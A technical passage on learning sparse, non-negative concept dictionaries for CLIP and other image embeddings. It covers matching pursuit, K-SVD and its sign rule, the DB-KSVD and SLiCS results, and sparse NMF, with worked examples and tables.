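Greedy coding can still pick the wrong atoms. Suppose a photograph of a cup and a book has the embedding (0.707, 0.707, 0), and the dictionary contains "cup" = (1, 0, 0), "book" = (0, 1, 0) and "desk" = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The exact code is 0.707 "cup" plus 0.707 "book". But "desk" has the highest inner product with the embedding, 0.943, because it overlaps with both objects, so the search picks it first. "Cup" and "book" then tie as the second pick. With k = 2, the search can add only one of them, and the cosine reconstruction is 0.949 instead of 1.

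With k = 3, the search also adds the other object, and the refit sets the weight on "desk" to zero. The final code is exact and has only two active atoms. Non-negative least squares can therefore remove an atom chosen by mistake, but only if k is large enough for the search to add another.

The refit also links the squared error to the cosine between z and the rebuilt vector Dw. At the least-squares solution, the residual is perpendicular to every active atom and therefore to Dw. If z has length 1, the length of Dw then equals its cosine with z, and the squared error is 1 minus the squared cosine. In the cup-and-book example with k = 2, the squared error is 0.1 and the cosine is √0.9 = 0.949. So when K-SVD's coding step lowers the squared error for an embedding, it also raises the cosine reconstruction.

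### A fixed count instead of a penalty

Orthogonal matching pursuit limits the number of active atoms without shrinking their weights, whereas the Lasso's penalty shrinks every weight. For the dog-and-beach photograph, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | "dog" | "beach" | Cosine with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
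| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.224 | 0.96 | 0.993 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.2875 | 0.6875 | 0.9997 |

Because there is no shrinkage, minor concepts in a picture keep their proper share of the total weight, provided the search has found the right atoms.

An advantage of the Lasso is that its problem is convex, so its result doesn't depend on the order in which atoms enter. In the cup-and-book example, the Lasso with λ = 0.05 finds both objects, but its coefficients aren't exact. It gives about 0.56 to each object and 0.15 to "desk".

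The Lasso also lets the number of active atoms vary with the picture. With a fixed k, a picture of a plain white mug gets as many atoms as one of a crowded street, unless the search runs out of useful atoms. The last few atoms for the mug may describe very little. To avoid this, the search can stop when the error falls below a threshold, with k as an upper limit.

Aharon and colleagues point out that K-SVD works with any coding method that can return at most k non-zero weights. They preferred orthogonal matching pursuit because it was fast, although a slower method called FOCUSS made more progress in each round.

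### Refitting one atom

Once every embedding has a code, K-SVD updates the atoms. To update atom j, it removes that atom's contribution from the reconstruction and looks at what remains:

Eⱼ = Z − Σ_{i≠j} dᵢwⁱ

Here wⁱ is row i of W, which lists the weight of atom i in every embedding. Each column of Eⱼ is what remains of one embedding after subtracting the contributions of all atoms except atom j. The product of the new atom and its weights should be as close to Eⱼ as possible.

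K-SVD keeps only the columns for embeddings that currently use atom j. Otherwise, the best fit would probably give the atom a small weight in almost every embedding, and the codes would no longer be sparse.

The remaining problem is to approximate a matrix E by a single column times a single row. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of E is a sum of such products, ordered by size, and the first one, σuvᵀ, is the best single-product approximation of E in squared error. The vector u has length 1 and becomes the new atom, and σv holds its new weights.

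Aharon and colleagues update the atoms one at a time, so each refit uses the latest atoms and weights. They also tried updating all the atoms in parallel from the same old codes. The parallel version converged too, but to a worse solution, and typically needed more than four times as many rounds.

### The sign rule

The SVD step can produce negative weights, which non-negative K-SVD does not allow. Even if every embedding had a positive weight on the old atom, some entries of σv may be negative, because the direction that best fits most of the residuals can point away from a few of them.

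The SVD also doesn't determine the sign of the new atom, because negating both u and v leaves their product unchanged. The choice of sign matters once the weights must be non-negative.

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, adapt K-SVD to CLIP and prove which sign is better. Take any atom b of length 1 and one residual e. With weight β, the squared error is

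‖e − βb‖² = ‖e‖² − 2β(b·e) + β²

This is smallest at β = b·e. If b·e is negative, the best permitted weight is zero, because the error only grows as β rises from there. The atom therefore reduces the error by max(0, b·e)², and adding up all the residuals gives

total error = ‖E‖² − Σ max(0, b·e)²

For the SVD's atom u, the inner products u·e are the weights in σv. Keeping u therefore reduces the error by the sum of the squared positive weights, and switching to −u reduces it by the sum of the squared negative weights. The rule is to choose the sign that gives the positive weights the larger norm, then set the negative weights to zero.

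Suppose the SVD returns the atom (0.6, 0.8) with weights (2, 1, −0.5) for three embeddings. Setting the negative weight to zero leaves a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. Flipping the atom's sign to (−0.6, −0.8) changes the weights to (−2, −1, 0.5), and setting the two negative weights to zero then leaves a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5.

Li and colleagues' majority rule chooses the sign whose weights have the larger sum of squares, even if most embeddings have weights of the opposite sign. With weights (2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the rule keeps the original sign because the positive weight squared is 4, while the squares of the three negative weights add up to only 0.75.

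The sign rule also guarantees at least half of the best possible error reduction. The squared positive and negative weights add up to σ², so choosing the better sign reduces the error by at least σ²/2. No atom can reduce the error by more than σ², even with negative weights allowed.

### Why the exact step is hard

The sign rule picks the better of two opposite atoms, but another atom may be better than both. Suppose two embeddings leave the residuals (0.9, 1) and (0.9, −1), and the current atom is (1, 0), with a weight of 0.9 for each embedding. The options compare as follows.

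| Atom | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Current atom, (1, 0) | 0.9, 0.9 | 2.00 |
| SVD's atom, (0, 1), with negative weights allowed | 1, −1 | 1.62 |
| SVD's atom after the sign rule | 1, 0 | 2.62 |
| Atom refitted to the first residual, (0.67, 0.74) | 1.35, 0 | 1.81 |

The SVD finds the best atom when weights can be negative, but removing the negative weight leaves a larger error than the old atom did. Refitting the atom to the one embedding that still uses it lowers the error to 1.81, the lowest possible without negative weights.

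The hard part is deciding which embeddings should keep the atom. If we knew the right set, an SVD of those residuals alone would give the best atom. But s embeddings have 2ˢ possible subsets, and each change of atom can change which inner products are positive. Li and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Gillis and Kumar that this problem is NP-hard. The number of subsets alone does not prove this, since some problems with many combinations can be solved without checking them all.

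A practical remedy is to alternate between the atom and its weights, starting from the result of the sign rule:

b ← Eβ / ‖Eβ‖
β ← max(0, Eᵀb)

The first line finds the best direction for the current weights, and the second finds the best non-negative weights for that direction. Neither update can raise the error, and in the example above, one round lowers it from 2.62 to 1.81.

Li and colleagues considered a related alternative that skips the SVD and starts from the atom's previous weights. It never raises the error, but in their simulations the SVD with the sign rule led to a better final approximation. This can happen in the two-residual example, where the alternation starts from the old weights, 0.9 and 0.9, returns the atom (1, 0) again and stays at an error of 2.

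### Non-negative atoms or only non-negative codes

Aharon and colleagues published a non-negative version of K-SVD in 2005, in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*. It requires both the atoms and the codes to be non-negative. It aims to find the building blocks of signals formed only by addition, such as an image made by laying several shapes on top of one another. Because one shape cannot cancel part of another, each atom tends to represent a single building block.

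Its coding step starts with an update that Hoyer had introduced for non-negative sparse coding:

w ← w × (Dᵀz) / (DᵀDw + λ)

The multiplication and division apply to each weight separately. After a few rounds, the algorithm keeps the largest weights, up to a chosen number, and refits them by non-negative least squares. The penalty λ therefore helps choose the atoms but does not shrink the final weights.

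To update an atom, the 2005 version sets the negative entries of both u and v to zero. It does this for both (u, v) and (−u, −v) and keeps the better result. It then alternates between refitting the atom and refitting its weights, replacing negative numbers with zero each time. Aharon and colleagues often found that this alternation barely changed the starting solution, so they skipped it whenever that solution already reduced the error enough.

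A test of non-negative K-SVD used 90 small images of digits, made by placing each of the ten digits in nine positions. Each of the 3,000 training signals was a random positive mix of five of these images. With noise-free signals, the dictionary learned after 60 rounds had an error of 0.70, compared with a norm of 9.49 for the true dictionary. Hoyer's method had an error of 0.81 after 1,500 rounds. K-SVD had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the exact number of atoms in each signal.

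Like ordinary NMF, this version can't reproduce the negative coordinates of centred CLIP embeddings. Hoyer's update also fails, because Dᵀz can contain negative numbers when z does, and multiplying by them would make some weights negative.

Decomposing CLIP embeddings requires non-negative codes and signed atoms, so the problem is a form of semi-NMF with a limit on the number of active atoms. Li and colleagues use this combination. The atom update only has to correct negative weights, and the coordinates of the atom u can keep their signs.

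To be non-negative, K-SVD must constrain the weights in its atom update as well as in its coding step. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a version of K-SVD for very large datasets, defines matching pursuit with signed inner products but updates atoms with the ordinary SVD, which can still return negative weights.

### When the loop converges

In the original K-SVD, the SVD step never raises the error. If the coding step also found the best code each time, the error would never rise from one round to the next, and it would converge because it can't fall below zero. Aharon and colleagues describe the end point as a local minimum, and a different starting dictionary may lead to another one.

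This argument does not hold with greedy coding, because the new code for an embedding may be worse than its old one. Aharon and colleagues suggest comparing the new code with the best code that uses the embedding's previous atoms, and keeping the better one. In their experiments, the error always settled without this check.

The non-negative version needs a second check because removing negative weights can also raise the error. Li and colleagues propose skipping an atom's update whenever the new atom and weights fit worse than the old ones. With both checks, the error can't rise at either step.

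The convergence guarantee that Li and colleagues give for their own method relies only on the check for atoms. They use labels to decide which groups of atoms an image may use, then fit all the permitted weights by non-negative least squares. This problem is convex, so their coding step finds the best weights. Greedy coding with a fixed k isn't guaranteed to find them, so that version needs the check on codes too.

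In practice, Li and colleagues left out their check because a temporary increase in error may lead to a better solution later. This happens in the two-residual example, where a check straight after the sign rule would reject the SVD's atom and keep an error of 2. Refining the new atom before comparing it with the old one avoids this problem.

### A recipe for CLIP

Non-negative K-SVD trains on image embeddings that have been centred and rescaled as in SpLiCE. Li and colleagues centre them with the image mean that Bhalla and colleagues computed. For very different images, such as medical scans, it makes sense to compute a new mean from the training set. Either way, the mean has to be stored, because new images need the same treatment.

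A random sample of the training embeddings is a simple choice for the starting dictionary. Li and colleagues got lower errors by starting from an SVD of the data, but they learned a separate small group of atoms for each labelled concept. A single SVD of 512-dimensional embeddings gives at most 512 directions, so it can't fill an overcomplete dictionary.

The right number of atoms depends on the purpose and the amount of data. Li and colleagues tried 5 to 20 atoms for each of 11 or 12 broad concepts, at most 240 in total. They found that too few atoms could not capture the variety within a concept, while too many made the concepts overlap. Valentin and colleagues used 4,096 atoms for image embeddings with 384 or 768 dimensions. For 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings, 1,000 to 4,000 atoms is a reasonable range to try first.

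K-SVD also needs enough embeddings to estimate each atom. If n embeddings each use k of the m atoms, an average of nk/m embeddings use each atom. With 100,000 images, k = 20 and 4,096 atoms, that is about 490. Rare concepts will appear in far fewer embeddings, so their atoms will be less reliable.

A k of about 15 to 30 keeps the codes as short as typical SpLiCE explanations. Valentin and colleagues used 32 for one set of image embeddings and 20 to 80 for language models. Plotting cosine reconstruction against k on held-out images shows how much each additional atom contributes.

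Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Code every embedding by non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, and keep the old code if it fits better.
2. For each atom in turn, collect the residuals of the embeddings that use it and compute the first part of their SVD.
3. Choose the sign, set the negative weights to zero, and alternate between atom and weights for a few rounds. Keep the result if it fits better than the old atom.
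4. Replace unused and duplicate atoms.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation. Matching pursuit doesn't need to recompute every inner product, since Dᵀr = Dᵀz − (DᵀD)w, and the program can compute Dᵀz and DᵀD once per round. For the atom update, Valentin and colleagues avoid a full SVD by finding the main eigenvector of EEᵀ, which for CLIP is a 512 × 512 matrix however many embeddings use the atom. They also train on batches, and recommend that each batch contain 10 to 100 times as many embeddings as an embedding has dimensions, or roughly 5,000 to 50,000 for CLIP.

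An atom that few embeddings use contributes little and may never improve, because the refit updates it using only those embeddings. Aharon and colleagues replace such an atom with the training example the dictionary currently represents worst, scaled to length 1. They also replace one of any two nearly identical atoms this way. Duplicates are a problem for K-SVD, and Valentin and colleagues found a cluster of almost perfectly aligned atoms in their dictionaries. The dictionaries were more coherent at small values of k.

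The test for duplicate atoms has to change when codes are non-negative. Aharon and colleagues use the absolute inner product, which also counts opposite atoms as duplicates and so makes sense only when weights can be negative. With non-negative codes, d and −d are used for different images, and deleting one would lose information. The test should therefore flag only pairs with large positive cosines, and opposite pairs should be listed separately for someone to inspect.

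Replacing atoms can temporarily raise the error, and the convergence checks do not cover replacement. It is safer to replace atoms in the early rounds and keep the set fixed towards the end. Li and colleagues trained for 10 rounds, and Aharon and colleagues allowed up to 80 on small artificial datasets. Training can stop once the error on held-out images levels off.

Coding a new image involves applying the stored mean and the same scaling, then running non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit with the learned dictionary. The training images also need a final coding pass, because their last weights come from atom updates made at different times. Comparing a rebuilt vector with raw CLIP embeddings requires undoing the centring, as in SpLiCE. Coding takes up to k rounds of searching and refitting per image, or more if a refit sets some weights to zero. This is slower than a sparse autoencoder's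 single step but requires no additional training.

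## K-SVD dictionaries on CLIP and other image embeddings

DB-KSVD and SLiCS both apply K-SVD to image embeddings, but neither exactly follows the method in the previous section. DB-KSVD learns its atoms without labels but allows negative weights. SLiCS keeps the weights non-negative but uses labels to decide which atoms an image may use. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about non-negative K-SVD without labels.

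### How DB-KSVD scales the algorithm

Earlier implementations of K-SVD handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of training examples. Valentin and colleagues wanted to decompose language-model activations, which have thousands of dimensions, using millions of examples. Double-Batch K-SVD (DB-KSVD) keeps the same objective but reorganises the computation.

Its coding step is plain matching pursuit, which stores inner products instead of recomputing them, as described in the previous section. With 4,096 atoms and 2,304 dimensions, updating the stored products takes about 4,000 multiplications per step, while recomputing them would take over 9 million. Coding an embedding typically takes less than a millisecond.

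The atom updates are harder to speed up because each one should use the latest version of all the other atoms. Aharon and colleagues got a worse solution when they updated every atom in parallel from old codes. As a compromise, DB-KSVD shuffles the atoms and splits them into batches, with one atom per processor thread. The threads update their atoms simultaneously and share the results before the next batch starts. With 128 threads and 4,096 atoms, a round has 32 batches, so each update misses at most 127 recent changes. Valentin and colleagues found that this did not slow convergence significantly.

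DB-KSVD also splits the data into batches of 65,536 embeddings and uses a new batch for each round of coding and updating, so the full dataset never has to fit in memory. In a fixed amount of time, many rounds on moderate batches worked better than a few rounds on the largest possible batches. The error levelled off after about 1.3 million embeddings.

A full run on 2.6 million embeddings, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, takes about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that ordinary K-SVD would take over 30 days, but they extrapolated this from a smaller problem. Run time rises steeply with k. With 4,096 atoms, one batch takes about 5 seconds at k = 20, 11 at k = 40 and 338 at k = 80, so forty batches at k = 80 would take almost four hours. CLIP embeddings have fewer dimensions, so they should take less time.

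A variant of DB-KSVD divides the atoms into Matryoshka groups, an idea borrowed from SAEs. With 4,096 atoms, the groups contain 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms. Each group contributes an equal number of active atoms, four when k = 20. The first group fits the embeddings, and each later group fits the residual left by the groups before it. This encourages the small early groups to learn broad concepts and the larger ones to fill in details. After training, a single coding pass over the whole dictionary is enough.

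### DB-KSVD's codes are not non-negative

Valentin and colleagues give a formula for matching pursuit that picks the atom with the largest signed inner product, which should almost always produce positive weights. However, they report that about half of the weights from the coding step were negative in their tests on image embeddings, so the program must have compared absolute values instead.

A half-and-half split is unsurprising if nothing controls the signs of the atoms. Before describing an atom in words, Valentin and colleagues flip its sign if its average non-zero weight is negative, but some images may still have negative weights for that atom after the flip. An atom described as "black puppies" could then be subtracted from an image, and non-negative codes are meant to avoid this kind of explanation.

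Allowing negative weights also makes a dictionary more expressive. Papyan and colleagues' argument about doubled dictionaries implies that 4,096 atoms with signed weights are as expressive as 8,192 atoms arranged in opposite pairs with non-negative weights. Non-negative K-SVD would therefore probably reconstruct embeddings less well than DB-KSVD with the same number of atoms.

### Tests on language models

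Valentin and colleagues first compared DB-KSVD with SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They used six metrics from SAEBench, a benchmark for dictionaries learned from language models:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when rebuilt vectors replace its activations.
- Automatic interpretability measures how well a written description of an atom predicts where the atom is active.
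- Absorption measures how often a specific atom takes over cases that a more general atom should cover.
- Sparse probing measures how well a few atoms predict a label.
- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.
- Attribute-value entanglement tests whether someone can change one fact about a thing, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

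With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard SAE on almost every metric except automatic interpretability. It roughly matched newer SAE variants on the other five metrics but also trailed them on interpretability. Matryoshka groups improved interpretability and absorption but slightly worsened loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. With 16,384 atoms, the groups no longer improved interpretability significantly.

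Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may get similar scores because both are close to the best possible result. That would be reassuring about SAEs, whose single-layer encoder looks crude compared with a search over atoms. But the two methods could also share a weakness, such as assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and we could not detect it from their similar scores.

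### Tests on DINOv2

Valentin and colleagues ran their image tests on DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. They embedded about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures with a small version (DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions) and a larger one (DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions), then learned 4,096 atoms with DB-KSVD and with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest weights.

Reconstruction is the share of the embeddings' variance that the rebuilt vectors explain. For sparse probing, a simple classifier uses the weight of a single atom to predict whether an image belongs to an ImageNet class, and the score is the average accuracy over 1,000 classes. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes what the eight images that activate an atom most strongly have in common. The score is the correlation between the atom's weights on 100 other images and CLIP's similarity between those images and the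 description.

| Encoder | k | Reconstruction, DB-KSVD | Reconstruction, SAE | Probing, DB-KSVD | Probing, SAE | Interpretability, DB-KSVD | Interpretability, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
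| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

DB-KSVD reconstructs the embeddings better in every row of the table, but some of its lead may come from negative weights. Valentin and colleagues coded both dictionaries by matching pursuit, to compare the atoms rather than the encoders. Only about 5% of the weights on the SAE's atoms were negative, compared with about half for DB-KSVD, so the SAE's atoms gained little from being allowed both signs. The table doesn't show how well the SAE would do with its own encoder, which most people would use.

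The SAE is consistently better at sparse probing, so its atoms correspond more closely to single ImageNet classes. DB-KSVD seems to spread the information about a class over several atoms. When the classifier could use five atoms per class on DINOv2-B at k = 32, the scores were almost equal, at 0.972 for the SAE and 0.969 for DB-KSVD. The single-atom score matters more for someone who wants each atom to mean one thing.

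The interpretability scores for DINOv2-B at k = 32, 0.802 and 0.797, are too close for the difference to mean much, especially since each averages only the 100 atoms whose weights vary most. The gap is much larger for DINOv2-S, and Valentin and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be less suited to lower-dimensional embeddings. If so, DB-KSVD might have an advantage on 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings, but two encoders are not enough to establish a trend.

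Explanations of individual pictures can also be odd even when the average is high. For a picture of a honeycomb, the five atoms with the largest weights included "Honeycomb structures" and "Hexagonal patterns in textured surfaces", but also "Stage curtains in shades of red". For a cocker spaniel, all five were about dogs, but three were for other kinds of dog, including "Chocolate Labrador Retrievers".

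The DINOv2 results may not carry over to CLIP. The tests did not compare DINOv2 embeddings with text embeddings, so they could not measure zero-shot accuracy or show whether the learned atoms lie near the embeddings of words. CLIP's training on captions may also produce a different mix of concepts.

### Near-duplicate atoms

The nearly identical atoms mentioned in the previous section appeared in the Gemma dictionaries with 4,096 atoms. Valentin and colleagues computed each atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom. These values were fairly high overall, with a spike close to 1. Matryoshka groups lowered them considerably, and the dictionaries with 16,384 atoms had relatively low values even without the groups.

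Near-duplicate atoms make codes harder to read. If two atoms both represent dogs, slight differences between pictures determine which one enters the code, so neither is active for every dog picture. This might help explain why a single DB-KSVD atom predicts a class less well than a single SAE atom, although Valentin and colleagues measured the duplicates on Gemma, not DINOv2.

The count may also be too low because Valentin and colleagues used signed cosines, which miss pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. These pairs are also duplicates when weights can be negative.

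### The earlier result on CLIP

In an earlier abstract, *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding*, Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues (2025) reported a far more favourable result for DB-KSVD on CLIP embeddings. They decomposed embeddings of SBU Captions, a dataset of captioned photographs, and report that DB-KSVD recovered about two thirds of the original signal, against one sixth for an SAE, and that its concept descriptions were more diverse and specific.

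Valentin and colleagues' later paper, presented at ICML, instead concludes that SAEs find strong solutions. The most likely reason for the change is that the earlier work used a weak SAE baseline. The TopK SAE's atoms explained roughly 75% to 87% of the variance of DINOv2 embeddings, so one sixth is very low. CLIP embeddings are also unlikely to be unusually hard for SAEs. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* compared five dictionary-learning methods on CLIP and three similar models, and the three SAEs among them gave the best balance of reconstruction and sparsity.

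The coding method may also have contributed. If the earlier SAE used its own encoder and the later one used matching pursuit, some of the original gap would be due to the encoder rather than the atoms.

The abstract doesn't give enough detail to settle this. It omits the type of SAE, how the SAE's codes were computed, the number of atoms and the value of k, and it does not define "signal". The later paper tracks both variance explained and relative error, which is the length of the residual divided by the length of the embedding. If "two thirds recovered" means a relative error of one third, the squared error is one ninth, so DB-KSVD recovered about 89% of the squared length and the SAE, at one sixth, recovered about 31%.

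It also matters whether the embeddings were centred. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is essentially the squared length of their mean. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of around 0.3 between CLIP image embeddings before centring, so a single atom along the mean would recover at least about 30% of their squared length. If an SAE recovered only a sixth of the squared length of uncentred embeddings, it would do worse than that one atom, which would suggest that training had failed. With centred embeddings, one sixth would be poor but less implausible. Without these details, the four-to-one ratio is weak evidence that K-SVD suits CLIP better than an SAE does.

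### SLiCS: groups of atoms for known concepts

SLiCS keeps its codes non-negative on CLIP embeddings. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) have since revised and renamed it in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, but the full comparison with SpLiCE below comes from the first version.

SLiCS learns a group of atoms for each broad concept on a list, such as "animal", "food" and "furniture". In the label-guided version, a training image labelled "animal" and "furniture" can use only the atoms in those two groups. The labels therefore replace matching pursuit, which selects the atoms in ordinary K-SVD, and there is no fixed k.

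SLiCS is mainly used to search for images by one part of a picture. For example, someone with a photograph of a dog on a sofa may want more pictures of dogs, with or without a sofa. SLiCS takes the part of the photograph's embedding that the "animal" atoms reconstruct and ranks other images by their cosine similarity to it. Plain CLIP retrieval uses the whole embedding instead, so it may rank a living room without a dog above a dog in a different setting.

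The pseudo-label version does not need labelled images. It compares each image with the concept words by zero-shot classification and treats the two best matches as the image's labels, because the images contain between two and three concepts on average. It still needs the list of concepts, and it uses the group size that Li and colleagues chose for the label-guided version with the help of detailed labels on validation images.

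### Retrieval results

Li and colleagues tested SLiCS on two photograph collections, MIRFlickr25K and MS COCO, with training sets of 2,000 and 20,000 images. They used two CLIP encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. In the broad task, a search for the animal in a dog photograph should return images with any animal. In the fine task, only images with a dog count as correct, although dogs are labelled only as "animal" in the training data.

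The score is mAP@20, the mean average precision of the first 20 results, which rises when more results are correct and when the correct ones come earlier. "SVD only" is the starting dictionary of SLiCS, built from a separate SVD of the images with each label. "Filtered SpLiCE" assigns every word in SpLiCE's list to the nearest concept and searches with only the words assigned to one concept.

| Dataset and encoder | Task | SVD only | SLiCS, labels | SLiCS, pseudo-labels | Plain CLIP | Filtered SpLiCE | SpLiCE |
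|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRFlickr25K, ResNet-50 | Broad | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.653 | 0.646 |
| MIRFlickr25K, ResNet-50 | Fine | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.578 |
| MIRFlickr25K, ViT-B/32 | Broad | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.669 |
| MIRFlickr25K, ViT-B/32 | Fine | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| MS COCO, ResNet-50 | Broad | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.628 | 0.707 |
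| MS COCO, ResNet-50 | Fine | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.496 | 0.584 |
| MS COCO, ViT-B/32 | Broad | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.684 | 0.737 |
| MS COCO, ViT-B/32 | Fine | 0.676 | 0.742 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 0.627 |

Most of the improvement on the broad task comes from the labels, not the K-SVD loop. On MS COCO with ViT-B/32, SLiCS raises the score from 0.791 to 0.929, but the SVD alone reaches 0.905. In all four broad comparisons, the SVD alone accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement.

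The loop helps more with fine distinctions on MS COCO, where the SVD barely improves on plain CLIP but SLiCS adds another 0.043 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with ViT-B/32. SLiCS appears to learn atoms that separate dogs from other animals without labels for dogs. On MIRFlickr25K, the loop adds 0.021 with one encoder and nothing with the other.

Replacing real labels with pseudo-labels preserves more than half of the gain on the broad task but none of the fine-grained gain on MS COCO. The pseudo-labels, which are CLIP's own predictions of what a picture contains, seem accurate enough to separate animals from furniture but too noisy to preserve the differences among animals.

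The comparison gives SLiCS one advantage, because plain CLIP and ordinary SpLiCE search with the whole picture and have no information about which concept the user wants. The table has no baseline that searches with the text "animal", which would provide that information without a dictionary, at least for the broad task.

Filtered SpLiCE has the chosen concept, but it still scores below plain CLIP everywhere. It also scores below ordinary SpLiCE in six of the eight comparisons, so sorting the words into groups afterwards usually makes the search worse. The results suggest that SpLiCE is a poor choice for this kind of search. They don't show that learned atoms are better than words in general, because SLiCS, unlike SpLiCE, had labelled or pseudo-labelled images from the same collection.

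Non-negative codes with learned atoms can also work well on embeddings that have no link to text. On DINOv2 embeddings, label-guided SLiCS scored 0.943 on the broad task for MIRFlickr25K and 0.984 for MS COCO, higher than on CLIP. But the loop doesn't always help. On embeddings from TiTok, a model that compresses images, the SVD alone beat the full method in three of four comparisons.

### Words for each group

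Li and colleagues also checked whether the groups correspond to sensible words. They took the 10,000 most common single words in LAION captions and centred their text embeddings. For each group, they picked the five words that its atoms could rebuild with the smallest error, using non-negative weights. Some of the results for MS COCO with ViT-B/32 were:

| Concept | Words with real labels | Words with pseudo-labels |
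|---|---|---|
| Animal | dogs, pups, horses, cows, puppies | horse, cow, horses, bear, dogs |
| Food | veggies, vegetables, pizza, cake, sandwich | meal, desserts, breakfast, healthy, cake |
| Appliance | kitchen, kitchens, bathroom, sinks, refrigerator | aircraft, toilet, plane, landed, locomotive |
| Electronic | office, workspace, television, tv, phone | phone, airplanes, midnight, plane, nights |

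With real labels, the words fit the concepts, even though the atoms were learned from images alone. But several of the words name places where the objects occur. "Kitchen" is the top word for appliances and "office" for electronics, so the atoms seem to encode the objects' surroundings as well as the objects. A label indicates that a picture contains a refrigerator, but not which part of the embedding the refrigerator accounts for.

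The pseudo-labels include clear mistakes, such as "aircraft" for appliances. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have assigned photographs of cockpits and cabins to these groups because the photographs contain electronics or appliances.

The words describe groups of atoms, and a single atom can be harder to name. Li and colleagues fed mixtures of two "animal" atoms to an image generator. One atom produced dogs, while the other produced cat-like and spider-like animals with stripes and intense colours.

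Near-duplicate atoms seem to be less of a problem in SLiCS than in DB-KSVD. In SLiCS, the average cosine was −0.056 between atoms in the same group and zero between atoms in different groups. But SLiCS has at most 240 atoms in 512 or more dimensions, which are much easier to keep apart than thousands would be.

The revised paper adds a version that replaces the K-SVD loop with an autoencoder. Li and colleagues introduced it because K-SVD's atom updates slow down as the number of concepts and atoms grows. A single layer computes non-negative weights, the labels switch off the groups for absent concepts, and training maximises the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt embeddings. They report that this version generally retrieves images better than the K-SVD version.

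## Non-negative matrix factorisation with a sparsity penalty

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) learns its atoms from data, as K-SVD does, but doesn't cap the number of active atoms. Sparse NMF adds the Lasso's penalty on the sum of the weights. The original form of NMF suits CLIP embeddings badly because it can't represent their many negative coordinates. Most work on neural networks therefore uses semi-NMF, which lets the atoms have negative coordinates.

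### Why NMF finds parts

NMF approximates a matrix Z by a product DW in which every entry of Z, D and W is zero or positive. Lee and Seung made the method popular in 1999 by applying it to pictures of faces, where the atoms looked like lips, noses and eyes.

As in the original non-negative K-SVD, the method learns parts because atoms can only add to each other, not cancel each other out. An atom that contained both an eye and a moustache would fit a clean-shaven face badly, because no other atom could remove the moustache. Atoms therefore tend to contain only things that appear together.

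Suppose three pictures are each described by two numbers, the amount of cup and the amount of book: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An SVD of these pictures gives the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), or "cup and book" and "cup minus book". It rebuilds the picture of the cup alone by adding the two directions, which cancels the book. Two non-negative atoms can rebuild all three pictures exactly only if one atom is the cup and the other is the book.

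Requiring non-negative factors makes the problem harder. Principal component analysis needs only an SVD, while NMF is NP-hard (Krishnamurthy and d'Aspremont, 2012, *Convex Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). Programs usually alternate between updating the atoms and updating the codes, and stop at a local minimum.

Non-negativity doesn't always produce clean parts. *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (2026) compares two versions of NMF on 2,429 face pictures of 19 × 19 pixels, with 49 atoms each. The version that favours widely spread atoms produced atoms for several kinds of eyes and noses, while the other version's atoms were much less sparse.

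### Hoyer's sparse objective

Hoyer, in *Non-Negative Sparse Coding*, combined NMF with sparse coding. Hoyer's letters for the data, atoms and codes are X, A and S, and the objective is to minimise ½‖X − AS‖² + λΣS. In the notation used so far, this is

minimise ½‖Z − DW‖² + λ Σ Wᵢⱼ, subject to D ≥ 0, W ≥ 0 and atoms of length 1

For a fixed dictionary, this objective is half of SpLiCE's Lasso objective, with the same λ. Hoyer's coding step is therefore Lasso coding, but the method also learns the dictionary.

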